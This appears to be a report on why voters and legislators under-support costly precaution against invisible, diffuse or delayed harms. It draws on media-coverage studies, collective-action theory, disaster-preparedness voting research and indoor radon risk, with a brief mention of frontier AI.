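# Political support for precaution against harms that stay invisible until they concentrate

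## Why some harms go unseen, and why that matters in politics

Governments often have to decide whether to impose a cost today to reduce a harm that most people cannot see, such as an odorless gas or a weakness in the banking system that shows only in a crisis. Political scientists, psychologists and epidemiologists have between them studied why such harms draw little attention and whether this makes voters and legislators less willing to pay for precaution. The same problem now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

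The news coverage a harm receives can be far out of proportion to the number of people it kills. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, while terrorism killed 16 in all of 2023. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes with the coverage each cause received in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease accounted for 29 percent of those deaths and 2.8 percent of the coverage in the *New York Times*, while terrorism's share of that newspaper's coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics, so partisanship explains little of the gap. Novelty explains more, because heart disease kills about as many people one day as the next. Editors may also have good reasons to follow a terrorist attack closely,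 since somebody intended it and may try again.

Natural disasters make a cleaner comparison because nobody intends them. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?* (2017) reports a finding by the economists Eisensee and Strömberg that for every person a volcano kills, nearly 40,000 must die of a food shortage to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. Their paper, *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), examined about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that American relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. Because the timing of the Olympics is unrelated to need, they concluded that coverage itself drives relief. This is unusually good evidence that attention changes what a government does, though it concerns help after a disaster and not precaution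 before one.

### Four ways for a harm to go unnoticed

People use the word "invisible" for at least four different properties, and a harm can have one without the others.

Some harms go unseen because people cannot sense them. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, but it can kill a family in one house in one night, so its harm is concentrated and fast. A cheap detector solves most of the problem.

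A harm may also be diffuse, with many people, places or years each bearing a small or uncertain share. Diffuse harms can still be noticeable, as traffic noise is. The causes of a harm can be diffuse too. *The Psychology of Pollution Control*, by the law professors Rowell and Bilz, gives the example of nitrogen that farms and towns release into the Mississippi River. One farm or town alone might cause no significant problem, but thousands together produce a "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico, where the water holds too little oxygen for most life. The polluters never see the result, and each knows of many others who could act first.

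A harm can also be delayed even when its source is visible. Anyone can see cigarette smoke, but the cancer comes decades later. Psychologists find that people discount the future unevenly, giving extra weight to the present. Rowell and Bilz give the example of a person who prefers $1 today to $2 in a week, yet prefers $2 in a year and a week to $1 in a year. This pattern appears if a dollar that arrives in *w* weeks is worth 1/(1 + 2*w*) dollars now. Then $2 next week is worth 67 cents, less than $1 today, but $2 in 53 weeks is worth 1.9 cents, about twice the value of $1 in 52 weeks. Someone with these preferences can sincerely favour a costly rule that starts next year and, when next year comes, want to postpone it again.

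Finally, a harm may look harmless below a threshold. Moderate amounts of nutrients do little measurable damage to a waterway, but past some level, algae bloom, oxygen collapses and the ecosystem can die quickly, sometimes beyond repair. In 2021 the dead zone in the Gulf covered more than 6,300 square miles, an area larger than Connecticut. Thresholds make precaution harder to defend politically because every year without visible damage looks like evidence that the rule is unnecessary, and sceptics can cite that record until the system crosses the threshold.

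An invisible harm is one that people cannot perceive directly and know about only through instruments, statistics or models. A harm that is spread out or delayed can be invisible in this sense even when people can see its source, because no doctor can tell which deaths the source caused.

### Two meanings of "concentrated"

The word "concentrated" is similarly ambiguous. In chemistry it means that there is more of a substance in the same volume. Rowell and Bilz define pollution as a "greater-than-desired concentration" of dangerous or impure substances. In politics the word usually describes victims. They are concentrated when a harm affects people in one place, at one time or in one group, so that others notice and can trace the cause.

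Newsrooms respond to disasters whose victims are concentrated in one place and time. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, tracked how 466 news sources in 123 countries covered 3,769 disasters. Foreign articles about the stricken country rose by 7.4 percent in the three days after an earthquake, but there was no robust rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Coverage also rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. Concentration and visibility alone don't explain the result for floods, which are easy to film and drown people together. The type, death toll and duration of a disaster explained only about 12 percent of the variation in coverage, so much of it depends on other factors.

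Physical build-up can happen without many people being hurt at once, and the reverse is also true. A chemical can build up in a remote lake without hurting anyone, and a coach crash can hurt many people without any build-up. But where harm starts only above a threshold, build-up may lead to many people being hurt at once, with decades of unnoticed accumulation causing a disaster within a single month.

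### Who organises

Political theory applies the same idea of concentration to money. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson started from the fact that a law that benefits a group benefits every member, including those who did nothing to obtain it. Each member therefore has a reason to let others do the work. Someone acts alone only if their share of the benefit, multiplied by how much their effort raises the chance of success, exceeds the cost of that effort.

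The textbook chapter *Special Interest Politics*, from OpenStax, gives the example of an air pollution rule that costs 10 companies $8 million each and brings an average benefit of $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The total benefit is $3.4 billion, more than forty times the total cost of $80 million. If a $2 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing from 100% to 50%, it would be worth $4 million to each company, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. A citizen who stands to gain $10 from the rule would not rationally spend more than that defending it, even if that citizen's letter settled the vote. Ten companies can also see which of them is not contributing, which 340 million people cannot do. Olson allowed that large groups do organise when they can offer members something that outsiders do not get, but that is hard to do for clean air.

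Citizens are also badly placed to punish politicians afterwards. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, while firms with large stakes give money to parties and candidates.

This argument also applies to visible harms. The citizens in the textbook example could know that their benefit is exactly $10 and still stay at home. Invisibility makes the imbalance worse, because people who cannot perceive the harm may put their benefit at zero, while each company knows exactly what compliance will cost.

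Many laws impose heavy costs on an industry for everybody's good, though Olson's logic alone implies there should be almost none. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to explain why. In the late 1970s, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson sent students into government agencies to test theories of "capture", in which regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. He thought those theories were misguided. The resulting 1980 book, also called *The Politics of Regulation*, sorts proposals by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few people or on many. The examples in the table come from Stanford University's teaching handout *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

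| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

In interest group politics, organised rivals compete while the public mostly watches. In client politics, a small group benefits, and the burden on each other person is too small to be worth contesting. In majoritarian politics, neither side has much reason to organise, so the outcome depends on broad opinion and how leaders respond to it.

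Precaution against diffuse harm often falls under what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, where a few firms bear the burden and everyone gains a little. In his account, such a rule can pass when someone speaks for the unorganised many and uses a scandal or crisis to make opposition embarrassing. The usual example is Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s. Some precautions don't fit this category, such as a rule that everyone wear a mask, which spreads its burden as widely as its benefits.

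Wilson's scheme sorts proposals by the costs and benefits that people perceive. If nobody notices a harm, a rule to prevent it has people who visibly bear its costs but no visible beneficiaries, which is a worse starting position than any in the table.

### How attention rises and fades

An entrepreneur needs an audience, but audiences lose interest. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 article on the environmental movement. At first only experts and advocates know of a problem. A crisis then alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem. Once people realise what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue passes into what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Cahn).

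Downs based his account of the issue-attention cycle on impressions rather than measurement. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorting them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. For the environment it was the 1970s, with 67 percent of all activity in that area. In the five areas where they compared the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Their measure is crude, since a government can reshuffle offices without changing policy. Still, it gives a reason to think that a short burst of attention can have long effects if legislators act during it, because the agencies they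 create remain after public concern fades.

The cycle of public attention need not follow the harm. *Understanding Environmental Problems*, by Dunlap, Lutzenhiser and Rosa, notes that pollution sometimes became severe without much public concern, and that attention to air pollution later swung widely while measured levels barely changed.

The alarm often starts with a focusing event, a term that the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. Officials and industry therefore have no time to agree on an account of it before the public hears. Groups that had been losing the argument gain an opening. In AI policy debate, "warning shot" is a narrower term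 for an incident that reveals a larger danger before that danger is realised.

Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, followed the discovery of buried chemicals under Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls. The US Oil Pollution Act followed the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*. In *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, the lawyers Wilson and Fuchs (2009) trace both laws to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. Oil spills come to mind more easily than slowly worsening water. Campaigners exploit this habit by publicising chosen incidents.

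The legal scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued that such campaigns can produce wasteful rules against minor risks while larger ones are neglected. Wilson and Fuchs reply that memorable cases are a reasonable guide when better data are lacking, and that Congress would otherwise have done nothing. But their main examples are campaigns that ended in action, which don't show how many disasters left the law unchanged.

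### The prevention paradox

Even an attentive public may find a good precaution unrewarding, because a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this point in the 1980s.

If a million people each have a 0.2 percent chance of dying from a pollutant over ten years, about 2,000 of them will die. A rule that halves the risk at a cost of $100 per person would save 1,000 lives at $100,000 each, which most governments would consider a bargain. But each person's risk falls only from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. Of every 1,000 people who pay, 999 would have had the same outcome without the rule, and nobody can identify the one person it saved.

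Protecting only the people at high risk often misses most of the harm, as Rose showed with figures on Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78 percent of the babies and so accounted for about half the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but accounted for 13 percent of cases.

Rose was writing about patients and doctors. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) extends his point to politics, arguing that public support for population-wide measures may be weak for the same reason. But voters may not reason as patients do, because they are deciding for the whole million rather than only for themselves, and they may well think $100 a fair price for saving 1,000 strangers' lives. A law also assures each person that the others will pay too. Rose's arithmetic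 explains weak enthusiasm better than outright opposition.

*The paradox of prevention* notes that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens", which gives television little to show. After successful prevention, the danger may also look as if it had never been serious, an effect known as the preparedness paradox.

### Support and salience

Support is the share of people who say they favour a rule when asked. Salience is the weight they give the issue relative to others. Pollsters measure salience with open questions, such as Gallup's on the most important problem facing the country, where respondents must think of the issue unprompted.

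American polling on pollution in the 1970s shows that support for environmental protection can persist after the issue loses prominence. In 1965, according to Resources for the Future, a research institute, 17 percent of Americans included cleaner air and water when choosing three national priorities from a list of ten. In late April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 percent did. Pollution then largely disappeared from answers to open-ended questions as inflation, unemployment and energy took over. Yet the share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in 1976, and in 1977, 68 percent preferred higher prices and taxes with more environmental protection to lower prices with more pollution. Support was weaker when people were asked about a specific trade-off. In the summer of 1977, Americans accepted laxer air pollution laws in return for more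 coal, by 48 percent to 41.

A legislator has reason to care both how many voters support a rule and how many would change their vote over it. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 favour a rule and 30,000 oppose it. If 5 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents would change their vote over it, backing the rule wins 3,500 votes and loses 6,000, even though most voters favour it. If a disaster raises the share among supporters to 10 percent, backing the rule wins 7,000 votes and so gains more than it loses, though nobody has changed their mind about the rule.

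Public attention also influences which issues reach the floor, because a legislature has limited time. Lavertu (2013) studied American laws from 1947 to 1992 that gave rule-making power to the executive branch. Public attention, measured with Gallup's question, was a far more robust predictor of how Congress delegated that power than conflict between the branches, which earlier scholars had stressed.

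### The hypothesis and its rivals

This suggests that fewer people may support costly rules against an invisible harm than would support equally costly rules against a visible harm of the same size. If so, support should rise when the harm concentrates and fall back as memory of it fades, even if neither the cost of the rules nor the underlying risk has changed. The polls of the 1970s tentatively suggest a weaker version, in which invisibility makes a harm less salient but has little effect on support for rules against it.

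People may also worry about an unseen danger if its name frightens them. Rowell and Bilz report that American laypeople tend to think the danger of a substance does not depend on the dose, and that natural substances are safer than artificial ones. People who reason this way may demand rules against a trace of an artificial chemical that no one can see or taste.

The weak response could have other explanations, most obviously cost. Ansolabehere and Konisky found that more than 80 percent of Americans worried about air and water pollution. In most years, about 55 percent worried about global warming, and few Americans would spend much to tackle it. Carbon dioxide is harder to notice than dirty water, but cutting it may also look more expensive, and this kind of poll cannot separate the two effects. A fair test would vary visibility while keeping the price the same.

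If lobbying by organised industry is what blocks a rule, the public should favour the rule while the law lags behind. If voters are following party cues, the signals they take from politicians they trust, people who face the same risk should divide along party lines and change their views when their leaders do. If distrust is the cause, opposition should come from people who accept that the harm is real but doubt that the government will manage it honestly or well.

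Honest doubt about the science is the hardest rival explanation to treat fairly, because people have to infer a harm they cannot see. Early estimates can be wrong, and someone who declines to pay for a precaution when the evidence is thin may be reasoning well. Such a person should change their mind as evidence of harm accumulates, even without a disaster. But self-interested doubt looks much the same from outside. Rowell and Bilz describe a polluter whose livelihood depends on a pesticide and who sincerely underestimates its harm. This is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by the conclusion they want.

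These explanations are also partly tied to invisibility. When people can't see a harm the way they can see smoke over their town, they have to trust whoever reads the instruments, which gives parties, lobbyists and doubters more room to persuade them.

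## Disaster preparedness: whether voters reward prevention

People can see a flood, but they cannot see the damage a levee prevented, because that would require knowing what the same storm would have done without it. Disaster policy therefore makes it possible to study the hidden benefit of precaution separately from hidden harm.

The US federal government spends much more on disaster relief than on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year in the United States, in 2008 prices. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. These figures come from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which examines whether voters gave presidents a reason to spend this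 way.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra combined three sets of records for about 3,100 American counties: federal spending by purpose, damage from natural disasters, and the vote in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election they estimated

*incumbent party's vote share* = *county effect* + *year effect* + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote share + error

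Damage, relief and preparedness cover the three years before the election. Each is expressed as the natural logarithm of one plus the dollars per resident, so that a few very large sums don't dominate the result. The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, such as being on a hurricane coast, and the year effect controls for nationwide changes, such as a recession. In effect, the method tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after spending there was higher than usual.

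Voters rewarded relief spending. The estimated coefficient on relief, *β*₂, was 0.454, so a rise in relief from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, which is 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2). Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising relief by 1 percent would cost about $122 million over a four-year term and win about 4,500 votes out of 100 million, or roughly $27,000 a vote.

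The estimate for preparedness was slightly below zero, not statistically significant, and fairly precise. Even at the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, raising preparedness spending from nothing to $10 per resident would win less than a fifth of a percentage point of the vote.

These estimates are less secure than experimental ones because presidents do not hand out relief at random. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more relief for the same damage, about 1.8 percent more for each extra point of vote share. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, and their results barely changed when they also controlled for factors such as income growth and other federal spending. But they had no measure of news coverage, so some of voters' apparent gratitude for relief may be a response to the coverage that comes with it.

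Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, and neither did preparedness spending. Since only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, the data cannot show whether people would reward a grant to strengthen their own house.

Healy and Malhotra also tested some explanations for why voters did not reward preparedness spending. If a later president were getting the credit, projects that began and ended within one term should have won votes, but they did not. If voters had short memories, relief in the final year before an election should have affected votes more than relief over three years, but the effects were similar. Healy and Malhotra call these voters "myopic" because they reward spending only after a disaster has happened, not because they forget quickly.

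Larger preparedness projects did no better with voters than smaller ones, which Healy and Malhotra took as evidence that poor visibility was not why voters failed to reward preparedness. But size is a weak measure of visibility, because a large grant for flood maps or for training emergency managers gives voters very little to notice.

### Where the $15 comes from

The paper also estimates that $1 of preparedness saves about $15 of damage, a figure repeated in later work on disaster policy. Healy and Malhotra began by relating each county's damage to preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles, again with county and year effects and with controls for earlier damage and relief. A 1 percent rise in preparedness spending was associated with a 0.105 percent fall in damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so that fall equals $49.4 million. Preparedness spending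 averaged $670 million over two cycles, so a 1 percent rise equals $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle.

Flood works last longer than that, so they added the savings in later cycles. They assumed that the interest rate is 4 percent a year, or 17 percent over four years, and that preparedness loses 6 percent of its value each year, which they converted to 26 percent over four years. They multiplied the first cycle's saving of $7.37 by 1/(1.17 × 1.26), or about 0.68, and multiplied by 0.68 again for each later cycle. The total is about 2.1 times $7.37, or roughly $15.

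The depreciation rate comes from studies of American manufacturing, and levees may last longer or fail sooner than factory equipment. The calculation also treats the link between spending and lower damage as causal. The $15 figure is an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next dollar would save less if officials had already chosen the most urgent ones.

The 0.105 estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.042 implies a return of about $3 to $27 per dollar spent, but the damage figures cover only property and crops, so the estimate leaves out lives saved. Preparedness looks worthwhile even at $3, and *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, gives expert estimates from $4 to $15. The evidence that governments underspend is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

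### What people want when asked

Election returns do not show whether voters want preparedness, so other researchers asked them directly.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no further information, the median share for preparedness was 48 percent. They stressed that this was significantly below half. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, interpreted the same figure as strong support because it is far above the share the government actually spends on preparedness. Federal relief spending was about thirty times preparedness spending between 1985 and 2010, which puts the actual share near 3 percent. Gilens and colleagues' interpretation is more convincing if the question is whether voters are holding preparedness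 spending down. But few respondents could have known the actual split, and people who divide money between two worthy causes may settle near the middle without much thought.

Bechtel and Mannino found that exposure to disasters did not predict support for preparedness, whether they measured it by respondents' own reports of how disasters had affected their household over ten years or by records of injuries and economic damage where respondents lived. Patience did predict support, but the most patient third of respondents gave preparedness only about two percentage points more than the least patient third.

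Information had a larger effect. A randomly chosen third of the sample read that Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, could have cost $7 billion instead of $100 billion if the government had invested more in preparedness. On average, they allocated $5.25 million (about 12 percent) more to preparedness than the control group, which allocated $44.4 million. Another third, who read only about the kinds of relief a government can provide, answered much like the control group. The effect of the Katrina information was similar among Republicans and Democrats, but it was modest. People who had read that preparedness could have cut Katrina's cost by 93 percent still split the money about evenly.

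The survey also described a dam that would cut the damage from a local flood by $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. Respondents saw a price of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support, on a scale that ran up to 100, was 62.9 even at $14 million, which is 70% of what the dam would save in one flood. Support was only 4.8 points higher at $2 million, a seventh of the price.

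State legislators seem to underestimate voters' interest in preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed legislators and the public across the United States. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators tended to believe that their constituents cared more about relief. They also reported being less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. After learning what their state was spending and what past disasters had cost it, members of the public wanted, on average, about six times the current amount for both purposes. That figure shows goodwill more than a considered budget, since wanting six times as much for both doesn't require choosing between them.

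Gilens and colleagues tried to make people choose between disaster prevention and relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after concern about Covid-19 had faded. Asked which the government should prioritise, 69 percent in 2021 chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Prevention stayed well ahead after respondents had read arguments for both sides. When asked for their thoughts on disaster spending before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30 percent brought up prevention and 33 percent brought up relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first, but only about half of the people in those groups wanted to spend more on it.

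The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra came from a survey question about a governor running for re-election. Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster prevention, and for one who had refused to. They did the same for disaster relief. Raising spending on prevention brought 3.3 times the electoral benefit of raising it on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief. Governors' decisions matter more now because federal cuts have left state and local governments with more of the cost, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

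These were hypothetical votes by members of an online panel rather than a random sample of the population. The survey also defined prevention as money the government spends "to prevent a future disaster", which gave respondents little reason to doubt that it works. To check whether people vote the way they answer surveys, Gilens and colleagues looked up state ballot measures on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of the 11 that legislatures had put to them in general elections, compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums on all subjects. With so few measures, one more defeat would have erased the difference. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that voters dislike paying for prevention when they are given a specific proposal.

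A newer experiment, *Prevention or relief* (2026), produced a similar result in a different way. American participants read about a fictional community facing a flood, whose residents either cooperated with government policies or did not, and rated either a relief policy or a prevention policy. Participants did not support relief more than prevention. When the residents had been uncooperative, participants were less willing to pay for relief, while support for prevention stayed the same and was higher than support for relief. Relief raises the question of whether the victims deserve help. Prevention has no identified victims, which is usually considered its political weakness, but here it meant that participants had no victims to blame.

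### Reasons to withhold credit

Voters who value prevention may still have good reason not to reward politicians who fund it. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which voters do not know whether an incumbent is spending on prevention for their benefit or for private gain. Waste is easy to hide in prevention spending, because a useful flood wall and a useless one look much alike until there is a flood.

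Voters' suspicion of corruption can reduce spending on prevention even when everyone wants more of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that voters believe 80 percent of incumbents are honest. Honest incumbents spend heavily on prevention half the time, when the projects are good, while corrupt ones always do because they can steer the contracts to friends. The chance that a heavy spender is honest is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67 percent, while an incumbent who spends little is certainly honest. Voters therefore have reason to trust the heavy spender less. Honest incumbents who understand this will cut back, which makes heavy spending look even more suspicious. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, but still re-elect them at very high rates.

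The model shows that underspending can occur without foolish voters, but it is less clear whether it describes American voters. Respondents in a study by Gilens and colleagues rated the risk of corruption, on average, between a fair and a good reason to favour relief, below several other reasons. But people can dismiss corruption as a general worry and still suspect a particular governor's contract. Voters also seem to judge competence partly by party. In Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, a poll from July 2026, when the president was a Republican, 63 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats were confident in the federal government's disaster preparedness.

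Rewarding relief can also be rational. A disaster lets voters learn how an incumbent performs, which they may not be able to do in quiet years. *Learning about Voter Rationality*, a theoretical article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, uses this to explain why events outside an incumbent's control can move votes even when voters are fully rational. Voters who reward relief may therefore be partly rewarding competence, which makes Healy and Malhotra's results weaker evidence that voters are short-sighted.

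Voters can also misjudge what prevention costs. In an experiment with real money at stake, Andrews and Ryan (2022), in *Preferences for Prevention*, found that people assume expensive problems have expensive solutions, even when told explicitly that the two are unrelated. They call this cost conflation. If a $10 million wall would stop a flood, for example, someone who conflates the costs will offer too little when the flood would do $20 million of damage and may overpay when it would do $200 million. Participants made both mistakes, failing to prevent small disasters and spending too much on large ones that had cheap solutions.

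*Climate Games*, by Andrews, Delton and Kline, describes a game often used in laboratory studies of disaster prevention. Each player starts with some money and decides how much to put towards a shared target. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left, and if it falls short, everyone loses it. A player who thinks the target is out of reach has no reason to contribute. Andrews and Ryan found evidence that heavy emphasis on the damage can undermine prevention because people come to see the disaster as too big to solve. This is a problem for campaigners, who often stress a harm's size to make it vivid. The Katrina text in Bechtel and Mannino's survey gave both the size of the loss and how much preparedness could have saved, and support rose.

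### After Katrina

Hurricane Katrina made the harm from government mistakes visible to the public by concentrating the victims. After most disasters, victims of such mistakes are scattered and hard to identify, according to *Hurricane Katrina*, an analysis of the government's failures. After Katrina, thousands of them were packed into places like the Superdome, a stadium in New Orleans, where television crews could find them.

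Katrina also influenced voters in California. State officials had warned in January 2005 that the Central Valley's levees could fail catastrophically. In 2006, after the hurricane, 64 percent of voters approved Proposition 1E, which raised $4.1 billion for flood control. Supporters cited Katrina in their argument printed on the ballot. In Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from most of the spending, 67 percent voted for it.

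Ordinary disasters did not have this effect. Across American counties, Healy and Malhotra found no significant link between the damage a place suffered and the preparedness money it received. Even Katrina's effect on opinion seems to have faded. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as the top priority. The difference between the two questions explains some of the fall, but probably not most of it. Officials' attention can also lapse. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date was pushed back to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit.

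Gilens and colleagues' surveys show a smaller sign of fading support. Between 2021 and 2023, support for more spending fell by 6.6 points for prevention and 3.0 points for relief, though respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

### Short-sighted, uninformed or misread

Voters' short-sightedness explains less than the title *Myopic Voters* suggests. Most people choose prevention over relief when asked, patience makes only a small difference to their answers, and relief from two or three years before an election wins about as many votes as recent relief. Some voters seem to discount the future, but too few of them, or too weakly, to explain why the government spent many times more on relief than on preparedness.

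Lack of information fits the evidence better, provided the missing information is about what officials have done. Learning how well prevention works shifted the responses of Bechtel and Mannino's participants by about 12 percent. Learning that a governor had paid for prevention produced a much larger reward in Gilens and colleagues' test. In real elections, voters would have had to notice preparedness spending that came to $1.59 per resident in the three years before the 2000 election, compared with $34.50 for relief, so it is not surprising that they failed to reward it.

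Politicians seem to misread what their constituents want, though the direct evidence comes mainly from Anderson and colleagues' study. But legislators who expect a levee to win them no votes are right, judging by election returns. Preparedness has broad support but is rarely on voters' minds, so an official who neglects it loses few votes until a disaster exposes the neglect. Publicity could change this, but the news media rarely provide it.

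In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency tried to publicise disaster preparedness through Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and civic leaders in the planning. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 percent more favourable to the party in the participating counties than elsewhere. Because the agency had not chosen the communities at random, Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint that voters will reward preparedness they can see. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where Project Impact later got some credit for limiting the damage.

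## Radon: a cancer risk left to householders

Radon is a radioactive gas that enters houses from the ground and collects indoors. Governments can build flood walls themselves, but most only advise homeowners to test for radon and make repairs. Researchers can therefore observe what people do about an invisible harm when they are not required to act.

### How radon causes cancer

Uranium occurs in rock and soil almost everywhere and decays, through several other elements, into radon, a gas with no colour, smell or taste. Radon disperses outdoors, but it also enters buildings through gaps in floors and foundations and builds up where ventilation is poor. Half of it decays in about four days, so levels in a house stay high only because the ground keeps supplying more. Insulation can make the problem worse. Hevey, Perko and colleagues (2023) report in *A psycho-social-environmental lens on radon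 air pollutant* that, according to research cited by UK officials, making English homes more airtight without extra ventilation would raise indoor radon by about 60 percent, causing 278 deaths a year.

Radon decays into solid radioactive particles, which can stick to the lining of the airways and give off alpha radiation. A single alpha particle can appreciably damage a cell, according to *Lung cancer deaths from indoor radon and the cost effectiveness and potential* (Gray, Read and colleagues, 2009). At low doses, doubling the radon therefore damages about twice as many cells, and most health agencies assume that the extra risk of cancer also doubles, with no safe threshold.

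Radon is measured in becquerels per cubic metre of air (Bq/m³), and one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Researchers estimate the risk by comparing radon levels in the homes of people with and without lung cancer. Data from nine European countries, pooled in 2005, showed 16 percent more lung cancer for each extra 100 Bq/m³. A 2020 analysis of 28 studies put the figure at 11 percent, according to Ritchie, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*.

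These percentages apply to very different baseline risks. Gray and colleagues estimated that a lifelong non-smoker in a British home with average radon has a 0.42 percent chance of dying of lung cancer by age 75, compared with 15 percent for a smoker. At 200 Bq/m³ the risks rise to 0.53 and 19 percent. Smoking also helps cause about six in seven British radon deaths, so avoiding either smoking or radon would have prevented them.

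A global estimate cited in *Radon-Induced Radiation Biomarkers* attributes about 84,000 deaths a year to radon in homes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimates about 21,000 for the United States. Such counts are uncertain. In *Lung cancer mortality attributable to residential radon in Germany*, Heinzl, Schnelzer and Scholz-Kreisel (2024) estimated 2,800 deaths a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 900 to 5,100.

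Most governments set an action level, a concentration above which they advise repairs. The World Health Organization recommends 100 Bq/m³. The American guideline is about 150, the level in Canada, Ireland and the UK is 200, and European Union law allows national levels of up to 300. If there is no safe threshold, these levels reflect judgments about cost and practicality, and a home just below one is almost as risky as a home just above it.

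### Why most deaths occur below the action level

Gray and colleagues' UK figures allow a rough estimate of where radon deaths occur. If risk rises in proportion to radon, each group of homes' share of the deaths depends on the number of homes multiplied by their average radon level.

| Radon reading (Bq/m³) | Share of UK homes | Average reading | Share × average | Estimated share of radon deaths |
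|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 91% | 16 | 14.6 | 70% |
| 50 to 99 | 6% | 68 | 4.1 | 17% |
| 100 to 199 | 2% | 133 | 2.7 | 9% |
| 200 or more | 0.4% | 304 | 1.2 | 4% |

The products in the fourth column add up to about 22.5, of which homes above the action level contribute 1.2, or 5 percent. Gray and colleagues estimate 4 percent because they also allowed for year-to-year variation in readings from the same house. A home in the top group has about 19 times as much radon as one in the bottom group, but the bottom group has more than 200 times as many homes.

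Radon causes about 1,100 deaths a year in the UK, but finding and fixing every home above the action level would prevent at most about 44 of them. This is another case of the prevention paradox, since removing all the radon from an average home would lower a non-smoker's lung cancer risk only from 0.42 to 0.41 percent.

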